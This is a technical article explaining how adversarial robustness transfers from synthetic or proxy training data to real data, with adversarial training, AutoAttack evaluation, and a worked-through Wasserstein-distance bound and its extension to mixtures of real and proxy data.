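# Transfer of robustness from proxy or synthetic training data to real data

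## Adversarial robustness and the use of proxy data

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately changes its input by a small amount. Training for it usually takes more data than ordinary training, and labelled samples from the real distribution $D$, which the classifier will face in use, tend to be scarce and expensive. Researchers therefore train partly or wholly on substitute data, most often pictures from an image generator. These data come from a proxy distribution $\tilde D$ that only approximates $D$, so a classifier that is robust on $\tilde D$ can still be easy to fool on $D$. Researchers who study robustness transfer investigate how much robustness can differ between the two distributions.

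### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of 77 papers on training data and robustness, gives the example of a stop sign that a vision system labels as a speed sign after small alterations.

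An attack on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ succeeds if the attacker finds a perturbation $\delta$, with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$, such that the classifier gives $x+\delta$ a label other than $y$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

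Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers and fixed the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker may change every one of them by 8/255. Changing them all by that much gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. The $\ell_2$ attacker may change a single number by 0.5, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. Neither budget contains the other, so a robustness figure is nearly useless without its norm and budget. Both budgets are small enough that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues consider resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient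 for robustness in a wider sense.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $L$ the loss, which is large when the network puts little probability on the right label. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most, and the trainer then looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that worst change, which is the outer minimization.

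Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between an approximate attack and an ordinary weight update on the perturbed inputs. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went outside the budget, and repeats, often ten times. With ten attack steps, each update requires about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

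### Measured robustness and proved robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so researchers instead report accuracy under a particular attack. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since another attack might succeed where that one failed.

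Evaluations can greatly overestimate robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD failed on one published network because its outputs were so extreme that the gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere. Dividing the outputs by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the network's decisions. To avoid such failures, they proposed AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers in nearly every case, by more than 10% for 13 of them. AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness, although Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimal test for new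 defences.

A certification method proves, for a given input, that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a loose one, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Why robust training needs more data

Much of the work on extra training data builds on *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attack on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. They argued that a shortage of data might be the cause, and supported this with proofs in a simple theoretical model.

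The model has two classes in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The centres have coordinates of size about 1, and each sample adds Gaussian noise of size about $d^{1/4}$ to every coordinate. A linear classifier whose weights are a single sample multiplied by its label of $\pm 1$ reaches 99% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ samples. If the number of samples is smaller than this by a factor of order $\log d$, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half, which is no better than always answering with the same class.

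A rough calculation explains the $\sqrt d$. The weights learned from one sample are mostly noise. On a clean test point, the noise largely cancels in the sum over coordinates, leaving a score of about $d$ with the right sign. An attacker prevents this cancellation by shifting each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This moves the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$, which exceeds the original score for large $d$. Averaging $n$ samples divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so the attack fails once $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

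The gap depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every feature is $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each feature to the nearer value then undoes any $\ell_\infty$ change smaller than 1, and one sample suffices for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. Xiong and colleagues describe later work in which the gap for linear classifiers vanishes when the classes lie much further apart than the perturbation budget. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is consistent with the gap in the Gaussian model, because the worst-case requirement of ordinary learning for linear classifiers already grows in proportion to $d$, well above $\sqrt d$. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs far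 fewer samples than in its worst case, and robust learning needs many more than ordinary learning does.

Ordinary networks usually tolerate long training well, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it makes adversarially trained networks less robust on test images, an effect they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, test error under attack reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while training loss under attack kept falling. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, test error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Stopping early prevents this rise in error, and none of the regularization or augmentation methods they tried in isolation improved much on that. The effect is more severe at larger budgets and fairly mild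 at 2/255, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

Extra data can prevent robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in adversarial training. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network whose AutoAttack accuracy fell from 54.4% at its best to 45.3% at the end of training. When they added a million synthetic images, accuracy stayed at about 63.5%. This fits the explanation that robust overfitting comes from a shortage of data, though Wang and colleagues describe its cause as still debated. Of the three generators tested in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), only a diffusion model produced images that prevented the decline.

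### What can serve as a proxy

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar et al., 2021) uses "proxy distribution" for any approximation of the real data distribution, and "synthetic data" for the special case where the samples come from a generative model. In practice, proxy data comes from three sources.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a generator only on the robust classifier's own training set, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They sampled new images from it and used an ordinary, non-robust classifier to assign them labels, called pseudo-labels. This process adds no new observations of the world, only the assumptions built into the generator's design, so it is not obvious that the new images should help at all.

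Unlike a generator fitted only to the training set, one trained on outside data can pass on information that the training set lacks. Wang and colleagues compared the two on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. Without synthetic data, the earlier baseline had a robust accuracy of 21.6%. Adding a million images from a generator fitted to TinyImageNet alone gave 23.4%, and adding a million from one trained on all of ImageNet gave 31.3%. The two runs also used different proportions of original to synthetic images, but that hardly explains a gap of about eight points. Results from the two kinds of generator shouldn't be ranked together.

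Photographs from another source also count as proxy data, because their distribution is not $D$. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images to CIFAR-10 and beat the best earlier robust accuracies by over 5 points. When they removed the labels from the extra images that come with SVHN, a set of house-number digits, the gain stayed within a point of the gain from using the true labels. The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures, which made synthetic data more attractive.

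Two kinds of generator come up repeatedly. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a network sees images with varying amounts of random noise added and learns to estimate the clean version. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, in about 20 steps for the model that Wang and colleagues used. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks in competition. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass, and a discriminator tries to tell its images from those in the training set. Each improves against the other, and after training only the generator is needed. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest and has nothing to do with attacks on classifiers.)

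The strongest adversarial training methods now routinely use images generated by diffusion models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 robust accuracy of 55.3% for plain adversarial training and 71.3% with 50 million synthetic images, or 72.0% when the classifier also learns from the diffusion model's internal features. Part of the increase comes from a different network and much longer training.

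Two questions remain: how much of a classifier's robustness on $\tilde D$ carries over to $D$, and what changes when real and proxy data are mixed, as they are in almost everyone's training. In a mixture, the real-data share $p$ is the weight on the real distribution, and the proxy has weight $1-p$. Researchers choose $p$, and it can differ from the fraction of real examples in the dataset. In their million-image runs, Wang and colleagues had twenty synthetic images for every original, but they filled 30% of each training batch with originals, so $p$ was 0.3.

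### Three meanings of "guarantee"

The word "guarantee" covers three different claims in this literature, and a change of distribution affects them differently.

One is a bound on average robustness. For a classifier $h$ and a distance $d$, Sehwag and colleagues define

$$\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\ne y} d(x',x)\Big],$$

the mean distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. An input that it already misclassifies counts as zero. Their transport bound limits how much this average can differ between $\tilde D$ and $D$. But an average can hide a great deal. Suppose one classifier has every input at distance 1 from an error, and another has half its inputs at distance 2 and the other half at 0. Both have average robustness 1. At a budget of 0.5 the first has 100% robust accuracy and the second 50%.

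Mądry and colleagues say that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed attack fools the network. The min-max objective is the expected worst-case loss, and for the usual cross-entropy loss, a bound on it limits the fraction of inputs open to attack. A misclassified input has probability at most one half on its true label, so its loss is at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. An expected worst-case loss of 0.07 therefore leaves at most about a tenth of inputs open to attack, but doesn't identify which ones. This bound requires the expectation to be over $D$, with the true inner maximum. Training instead yields an average over a finite sample, possibly from $\tilde D$, with a maximum that PGD only approximates from below.

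A certificate proves that the classifier's label stays constant within some radius of a single input, though not that the label is right. This claim doesn't refer to any data distribution, so a certificate for a real input is just as valid if the classifier was trained without any real images. The training data do affect the share of real inputs that get both a correct label and a large enough radius. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training data raised that share by up to 5.28 percentage points.

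## A bound on the robustness lost between proxy and real data

Sehwag and colleagues proved that a classifier's average robustness on real data differs from its average robustness on proxy data by at most the distance between the two distributions, for a suitable definition of distance. The result holds for every classifier, and the proof takes only a few lines. But the bound applies to average robustness, so deriving a guarantee about robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget takes extra work.

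### Average robustness and the distance between distributions

Average robustness, $\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)$, is the mean over $D$ of the margin $r_h(x,y)=\inf_{h(x')\ne y} d(x',x)$, the distance from an input to its nearest error.

An attacker whose budget is smaller than the margin fails on that input, and one with a larger budget succeeds.

A less accurate classifier can even have higher average robustness. Suppose the real distribution consists of two equally likely numbers, $2$ with a positive label and $-2$ with a negative one. The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x)$ has margin 2 at both points, so its average robustness is 2. The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x-100)$ labels both points negative. Its margin is 0 at $2$, which it misclassifies, and 102 at $-2$, so its average robustness is 51. Pixel values have a limited range, so image classifiers can't have such extreme margins.

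The conditional Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\Big[\inf_{J\in\mathcal J(D|y,\,\tilde D|y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)\sim J}\,[d(x,\tilde x)]\Big].$$

Here $D|y$ is the distribution of real inputs in class $y$, and $\tilde D|y$ is its proxy counterpart. Each $J$ is a plan for pairing real inputs $x$ with proxy inputs $\tilde x$ that uses all the probability in both distributions. The inner expectation is the average distance between paired inputs, the infimum is the smallest such average over all plans, and the outer expectation averages over the classes.

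The pairing has to stay within classes. Suppose a proxy has the same two points as above with the labels swapped. If we ignore labels, the distance between the distributions is zero, yet $\mathrm{sign}(x)$ misclassifies every proxy input and its average robustness drops from 2 to 0. The cwd is 4, because each class has to move from one point to the other. Wrong pseudo-labels increase the cwd in the same way, because a synthetic cat labelled as a dog must be paired with a real dog.

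Total variation distance would be a poor substitute for cwd. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that total variation takes its maximum value of 1 whenever two distributions don't overlap, even if they lie very close together. A transport distance such as cwd is still smaller for distributions that are close together than for those that are far apart.

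### Where the robustness goes

Suppose a learning algorithm trains $h$ on a set $S$ of $n$ samples from $\tilde D$, and write $\hat S$ for the distribution that gives each of those samples equal weight. Sehwag and colleagues split robustness on real data into three parts:

$$\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)=\underbrace{\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\hat S)}_{\text{on the training sample}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\hat S)\big)}_{\text{from sample to proxy}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)-\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)\big)}_{\text{from proxy to real}}.$$

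Averaged over training sets, robustness on $D$ is at least the expected robustness on the training sample minus the absolute values of the other two expected differences. These absolute values are the generalization penalty and the distribution-shift penalty.

Someone who cannot get more than 50,000 photographs can still sample millions of images from a generator. A larger sample generally lowers the generalization penalty, but it does not bring $\tilde D$ closer to $D$. Sehwag and colleagues therefore concentrated on the distribution-shift penalty and looked for a bound that depends only on the two distributions, not on the classifier.

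### The theorem and its proof

Their main theorem assumes that every class has the same frequency in $D$ and $\tilde D$. Then for any classifier $h$,

$$\big|\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)\big|\le \mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D).$$

To prove it, take a real input $x$ and a proxy input $\tilde x$ of the same class $y$, and let $x'$ be any point that $h$ doesn't label $y$. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,x')\le d(x,\tilde x)+d(\tilde x,x')$. Choosing $x'$ as close to $\tilde x$ as possible gives

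$$r_h(x,y)\le r_h(\tilde x,y)+d(x,\tilde x).$$

So if the classifier has a wide margin at a proxy input, it also has a fairly wide margin at any real input nearby.

Taking expectations of both sides under the optimal transport plan between the real and proxy inputs of class $y$ shows that the average real margin in the class is at most the average proxy margin plus the average distance between paired inputs. Averaging over classes with the real frequencies $\pi_y$ then turns the left side into $\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)$ and the distance term into the cwd. The remaining term is $\sum_y \pi_y\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim\tilde D|y}[r_h(\tilde x,y)]$, which equals $\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)$ because the proxy has the same class frequencies. This gives one direction of the inequality, and exchanging the roles of $D$ and $\tilde D$ gives the other.

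Without equal frequencies the theorem is false. Suppose the images within each class have the same distribution in both data sets, so the cwd is zero, and a classifier has an average margin of 10 on cats and 0 on dogs. If half the real images are cats, average robustness on real data is 5. If 90% of the proxy images are cats, it is 9 on the proxy. When the proxy frequencies are $\tilde\pi_y$ instead, the same proof gives

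$$\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)\le \mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)+\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)+\sum_y(\pi_y-\tilde\pi_y)\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim\tilde D|y}\big[r_h(\tilde x,y)\big].$$

If a generator takes the class as an input, the user can set the class frequencies. For CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues used a diffusion model without this input. They labelled its images with a separate classifier, so the class frequencies depended on both the generator and the classifier.

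The proof does not require the network to be smooth, because even when the output changes abruptly between two nearby inputs, their distances to the nearest error differ by no more than the distance between the two inputs. Bounds on the average loss are harder to obtain. Kumar and colleagues note that earlier transport bounds of that kind involve the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change, which becomes extremely large for deep networks.

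Sehwag and colleagues also sketch a more geometric proof. It replaces every real input with its nearest error and keeps the original label, which gives a distribution $D'$ on which $h$ is always wrong. The cwd between $D$ and $D'$ is exactly $\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)$. Average robustness is therefore the transport distance from the data to the nearest distribution on which the classifier always fails. This means that two data distributions that are close together must have nearly the same average robustness.

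The same argument could be applied to the generalization penalty by treating the training sample as a proxy for the distribution it came from. In high dimensions the resulting bound is very weak, because a sample approaches its distribution very slowly in transport distance. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives a bound on out-of-sample loss that holds with probability at least $1-K\exp(-KN\varepsilon^n)$, where $N$ is the number of samples, $n$ the input dimension, $K$ a constant that depends on the dimension, and $\varepsilon$ here a transport distance. For CIFAR-10 images $n$ is 3,072, and with $\varepsilon=0.5$ the factor $\varepsilon^n$ is about $10^{-925}$, which is too small for any feasible number of samples to offset. The paper also cites another researcher's bound that avoids the dependence on dimension but requires stronger assumptions about the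 loss and the data.

### A one-dimensional example

The bound is met exactly when the classifier is again $\mathrm{sign}(x)$, with real points at $\pm2$ and proxy points at $\pm2.5$, each labelled by its sign. Average robustness is 2 on the real distribution and 2.5 on the proxy, a difference of 0.5. The optimal transport plan moves every point by 0.5, so the cwd is also 0.5.

With a budget of 2.2, the attacker can move the proxy point at 2.5 down only to 0.3, where the classifier is still right. The same holds on the negative side, so robust accuracy on the proxy is 100%. But the attacker can move the real point at 2 to $-0.2$, where the classifier is wrong, so robust accuracy on the real data is 0%.

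The collapse also happens with a smaller gap. With proxy points at $\pm2.01$ and a budget of 2.005, the cwd is only 0.01, but robust accuracy still falls from 100% to 0%. So a small cwd alone can't guarantee that robust accuracy carries over to real data at the same budget.

### Robust accuracy at a fixed budget

A guarantee becomes possible if the classifier withstands a larger budget on the proxy than it needs to withstand on the real data. Write $\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(h,D)$ for robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$, measured with the same distance $d$ as the cwd. If the class frequencies are equal, then for any extra budget $t>0$,

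$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(h,D)\;\ge\;\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon+t}(h,\tilde D)-\frac{\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)}{t}.$$

The proof uses the same pairing as before. Suppose $h$ classifies the proxy input $\tilde x$ correctly under every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon+t$, and its real partner $x$ lies within $t$ of it. Every point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ then lies within $\varepsilon+t$ of $\tilde x$, so $h$ labels them all correctly and $x$ is robust at budget $\varepsilon$. A real input can therefore fail at budget $\varepsilon$ only if its partner fails at budget $\varepsilon+t$ or lies more than $t$ away. The average distance between partners is the cwd, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $\mathsf{cwd}/t$ of the pairs are more than $t$ apart.

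In the example, with a budget of 1 and $t=1.4$, the proxy points remain robust at a budget of 2.4, so the guaranteed robust accuracy on the real data is $1-0.5/1.4$, or about 64%. The true robust accuracy is 100%. At a budget of 2.2, $t$ would have to be below 0.3 for the proxy points to remain robust, and the subtracted term would exceed 1. The true robust accuracy at this budget is zero, so the guarantee has to be empty.

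For other distributions, the bound can be arbitrarily close to the true robust accuracy. Suppose the proxy inputs are still at $\pm2.5$, nine tenths of the real inputs are there too, and the remaining tenth are just inside $\pm0.5$. The cwd is then slightly over 0.2. At a budget of 0.5, we can take $t$ slightly below 2, which guarantees a robust accuracy of just under 90%, and the true value is 90%. A better guarantee would therefore need more information about the distributions than the cwd.

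This guarantee is very demanding at the budgets used for images. Suppose we want robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and have tested the classifier on synthetic images at twice that budget. Then $t$ is 8/255, and limiting the subtracted term to 5 percentage points requires a cwd of at most 0.4/255. Stored pixel values come in steps of 1/255, so two different images are at least 1/255 apart. An average distance of 0.4/255 would therefore require at least 60% of the pairs to be identical images, far more than we can expect from a generator that produces new pictures. The bound on average robustness is also uninformative once the cwd exceeds the average robustness on the proxy. Both inequalities are correct, but they probably can't explain the gains from synthetic images in practice.

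Researchers in other fields have used the same argument. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) covers the case in which data from the new distribution are not attacked. If two distributions are within a Wasserstein distance $\mu$, the failure rate on the second is at most the failure rate on the first under attacks of size $R$, plus $\mu/R$. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply this bound to sets that should contain the future path of a physical system. They fitted the sets to 1,000 simulated paths at a time and tested them on 3,000 paths from slightly shifted distributions. The share of paths that left the sets always stayed below the bound. They warn that $\mu/R$ can become large for very different distributions unless one adjusts $R$.

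If every proxy input lies within $t$ of its real partner, the subtracted term is zero. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) contains a result of this kind for poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to harm the classifier. If no input has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, the error rate on the clean original data is at most the error rate on the poisoned data under attack at budget $\varepsilon$. In the $\pm2$ example every point moves by exactly 0.5, so 100% robust accuracy on the proxy at budget 2.4 implies 100% on the real data at budget 1.9. The condition is hard to satisfy with a generator, because it fails if the generator never produces some kind of real image, even a rare one.

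### Whether the bound can be improved

Sehwag and colleagues showed that no smaller bound can hold for every classifier and every pair of distributions. For any real distribution $D$, any classifier $h$ with average robustness $\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)$, and any number $c$ up to that value, there is a proxy for which the difference in average robustness and the cwd both equal $c$. This result requires the distance $d$ to be homogeneous, meaning that moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along a line segment covers a fraction $\alpha$ of its length.

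We build this proxy by moving each real input a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its nearest error and keeping its label. An input with margin $r$ then has margin $(1-\alpha)r$, because any closer error would have been within $r$ of the original input. Average robustness therefore falls by $\alpha\,\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)$. The inputs move by the same amount on average, so the cwd is at most this amount, and the main theorem gives the matching lower bound. Setting $\alpha=c/\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)$ gives the result.

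This proxy makes the classifier look less robust than it is on real data, which is harmless. But the argument also works with the roles exchanged. If we move the proxy's inputs towards the classifier's errors and call the result the real distribution, the proxy makes the classifier look more robust than it is on real data. The one-dimensional example has this form, since moving the proxy points at $\pm2.5$ a fifth of the way towards zero puts them at $\pm2$.

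In both versions someone picks the classifier first and then builds a distribution against it. In practice the real distribution exists beforehand, and the classifier comes from a learning algorithm that has seen samples of the proxy. Sehwag and colleagues therefore left open whether some algorithm $L$ loses far less than the bound allows, for any two distributions:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\tilde D^n,\;h\leftarrow L(S)}\big[\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)-\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)\big]\Big|\ll\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D).$$

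As stated, a useless algorithm can satisfy this. If it always outputs a very fine checkerboard of labels, every margin is close to zero on both distributions, so there is almost no robustness to lose. The algorithm should also have to be robust on the proxy, but then it can't succeed for every pair of distributions. In the $\pm2$ example, if a classifier labels all four points correctly, its margins at the two real points add up to at most 4, the distance between them, so its average robustness there is at most 2. The same reasoning gives at most 2.5 on the proxy. An algorithm whose classifier reaches 2.5 on the proxy and labels the real points correctly therefore loses at least 0.5, which equals the cwd.

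This leaves open whether some algorithm loses much less robustness on the pairs of real and proxy distributions that matter in practice, such as photographs and the output of a good generator. The real images in such pairs aren't proxy images pushed towards one classifier's mistakes, so the actual loss could be much smaller than the cwd.

### A check on Gaussian data

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the bound with measured differences in robustness on artificial data, where they knew both distributions exactly. They robustly trained a four-layer convolutional network on ten classes, each a 128-dimensional normal distribution. They made proxies by changing the means and covariances of the classes. For each proxy, they measured the network's average robustness and the proxy's distance from the original distribution.

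They replaced the Wasserstein-1 distance in the theorem with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which takes the square root of the average squared distance moved. For two normal distributions with means $\mu,\tilde\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma,\tilde\Sigma$ it has an exact formula:

$$W_2^2=\|\mu-\tilde\mu\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma+\tilde\Sigma-2\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\tilde\Sigma\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

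Wasserstein-2 is never smaller than Wasserstein-1, so it gives a valid but looser bound. The measured differences in average robustness all stayed below it.

The looseness was probably slight. If only the mean of a class changes, the two distances are equal. If a spherical normal distribution in 128 dimensions only becomes wider or narrower, they differ by about 0.2%. But since the theorem already guarantees the outcome, the check mainly confirms that the measurements were sound. It can't show how tight the bound is for images, whose distribution nobody knows.

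### Later bounds on accuracy and risk

Several later papers bound a classifier's accuracy or expected loss on a new distribution instead of its average margin. Kumar and colleagues do so for classifiers that add random noise to each input before labelling it. Their distance is infinite between inputs with different labels, so with equal class frequencies it amounts to the cwd. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and the $\ell_2$ norm, the noisy classifier's accuracy differs between the two distributions by at most

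$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mathsf{cwd}(D,\tilde D)}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the Gaussian error function. When two inputs are close together, their noisy versions overlap heavily, so any classifier does almost equally well on both. For small distances the bound is about $0.4\,\mathsf{cwd}/\sigma$. More noise therefore makes the accuracy more stable across distributions, although it usually lowers the accuracy itself.

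The result also covers attacks, because an attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves the real distribution by at most $\varepsilon$. If the attacker can't see the noise in advance, accuracy on attacked real inputs is at least accuracy on unperturbed proxy inputs minus the expression above, with $\mathsf{cwd}+\varepsilon$ in place of the cwd. With $\sigma=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.25$ and a cwd of 0.05, the subtracted term is about 24 percentage points, of which about 4 come from the difference between the distributions. The result shows that a special kind of classifier can have much better fixed-budget guarantees than classifiers in general, which can lose all their robustness even when the cwd is tiny. It doesn't answer the question that Sehwag and colleagues left open, because that question is about average margins and this result is about accuracy.

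*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives an upper bound on risk after the shift from a limit on transport distance and a proved limit on how fast the loss can change. It assumes that a given input has the same label probabilities under both distributions, and does not claim that the bound is tight.

Work on domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one distribution has to work on another, measures the distance between distributions by how classifiers behave on them. *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the expected loss under attack on the target (here, the real distribution) by the loss under attack on the source (the proxy), plus an adversarial discrepancy and further terms. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over pairs of classifiers from the chosen family, between how easily an attacker can make the two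 disagree on $D$ and how easily on $\tilde D$.

This bound uses the same budget on both sides, so in the $\pm2$ example it must allow for the total collapse at 2.2. Two classifiers that switch from negative to positive at 0 and at 0.01 disagree only between those points. An attacker with a budget of 2.2 can reach that interval from $\pm2$ but not from $\pm2.5$, so the discrepancy is 1, the largest possible value for an error rate, and the bound is vacuous.

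Deng and colleagues also proved that, for linear models, a measure of complexity that appears in such bounds is always larger with an attacker than without one. They use this to explain why robustness is harder to transfer than ordinary accuracy. However, they are comparing upper bounds, and the actual loss can be small even when its upper bound is larger.

*TAROT* (2025) and *DART* (2024) refine this approach. *TAROT* uses a distance that compares disagreement under attack on the target with disagreement on unperturbed source data. The bound in *DART* has three main terms besides sampling error: the loss on the source, a distance from the source to the worst-case attacked version of the target, and the lowest joint loss that a single classifier can reach on both. The last term depends on target labels, which domain adaptation usually assumes to be missing. Researchers who add synthetic images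 to a labelled training set have some real labels, so they could at least estimate it.

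## How mixing real and proxy data changes the bounds

Giving the real distribution a share $p$ of the training mixture multiplies the distribution-shift penalty by $1-p$. But the real sample is usually much smaller than the proxy sample, so giving it more weight makes the training objective noisier. The best mixture depends on the relative size of these two effects.

### The mixture theorem

Write $\bar D=pD+(1-p)\tilde D$ for the mixture. To sample from it, draw a real example with probability $p$ and a proxy example otherwise. Sehwag and colleagues proved that if $D$ and $\tilde D$ have the same class frequencies, then for any classifier $h$,

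$$\big|\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\bar D)-\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)\big|\le(1-p)\,\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D).$$

By the paper's main theorem, it is enough to show that the cwd between $D$ and the mixture $\bar D$ is at most $(1-p)\,\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)$. Within each class, one can turn the real distribution into the mixture by leaving a share $p$ of the real probability in place and moving the remaining $1-p$ to the proxy along the optimal transport plan. The transport cost is then $1-p$ times that of moving the whole distribution, and averaging over the classes gives the result.

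There is an even shorter proof, and it gives an exact answer. Average robustness is the expectation of the margin $r_h(x,y)$, and the margin depends only on the classifier and the labelled input. It is therefore linear in the distribution:

$$\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\bar D)=p\,\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)+(1-p)\,\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D).$$

Subtracting $\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)$ from both sides leaves

$$\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\bar D)-\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)=(1-p)\big(\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)\big).$$

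The gap for the mixture is exactly $1-p$ times the gap for the proxy alone, even if the class frequencies differ. Robust accuracy is also an expectation, so its gap shrinks by the same factor.

In the earlier example, the real points are at $\pm2$, the proxy points are at $\pm2.5$ and the classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x)$. With $p=0.4$, average robustness on the mixture is $0.4\times2+0.6\times2.5=2.3$. This is 0.3 above the real value of 2, compared with 0.5 for proxy data alone. At a budget of 2.2, robust accuracy is 60% on the mixture and still 0% on the real data, so the gap in robust accuracy falls from 100 percentage points to 60.

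Mixing has made the classifier's robustness on the training distribution a better guide to its robustness on $D$, but the classifier is no more robust on real data than before. Testing a finished classifier on held-out real inputs is a simpler way to evaluate it.

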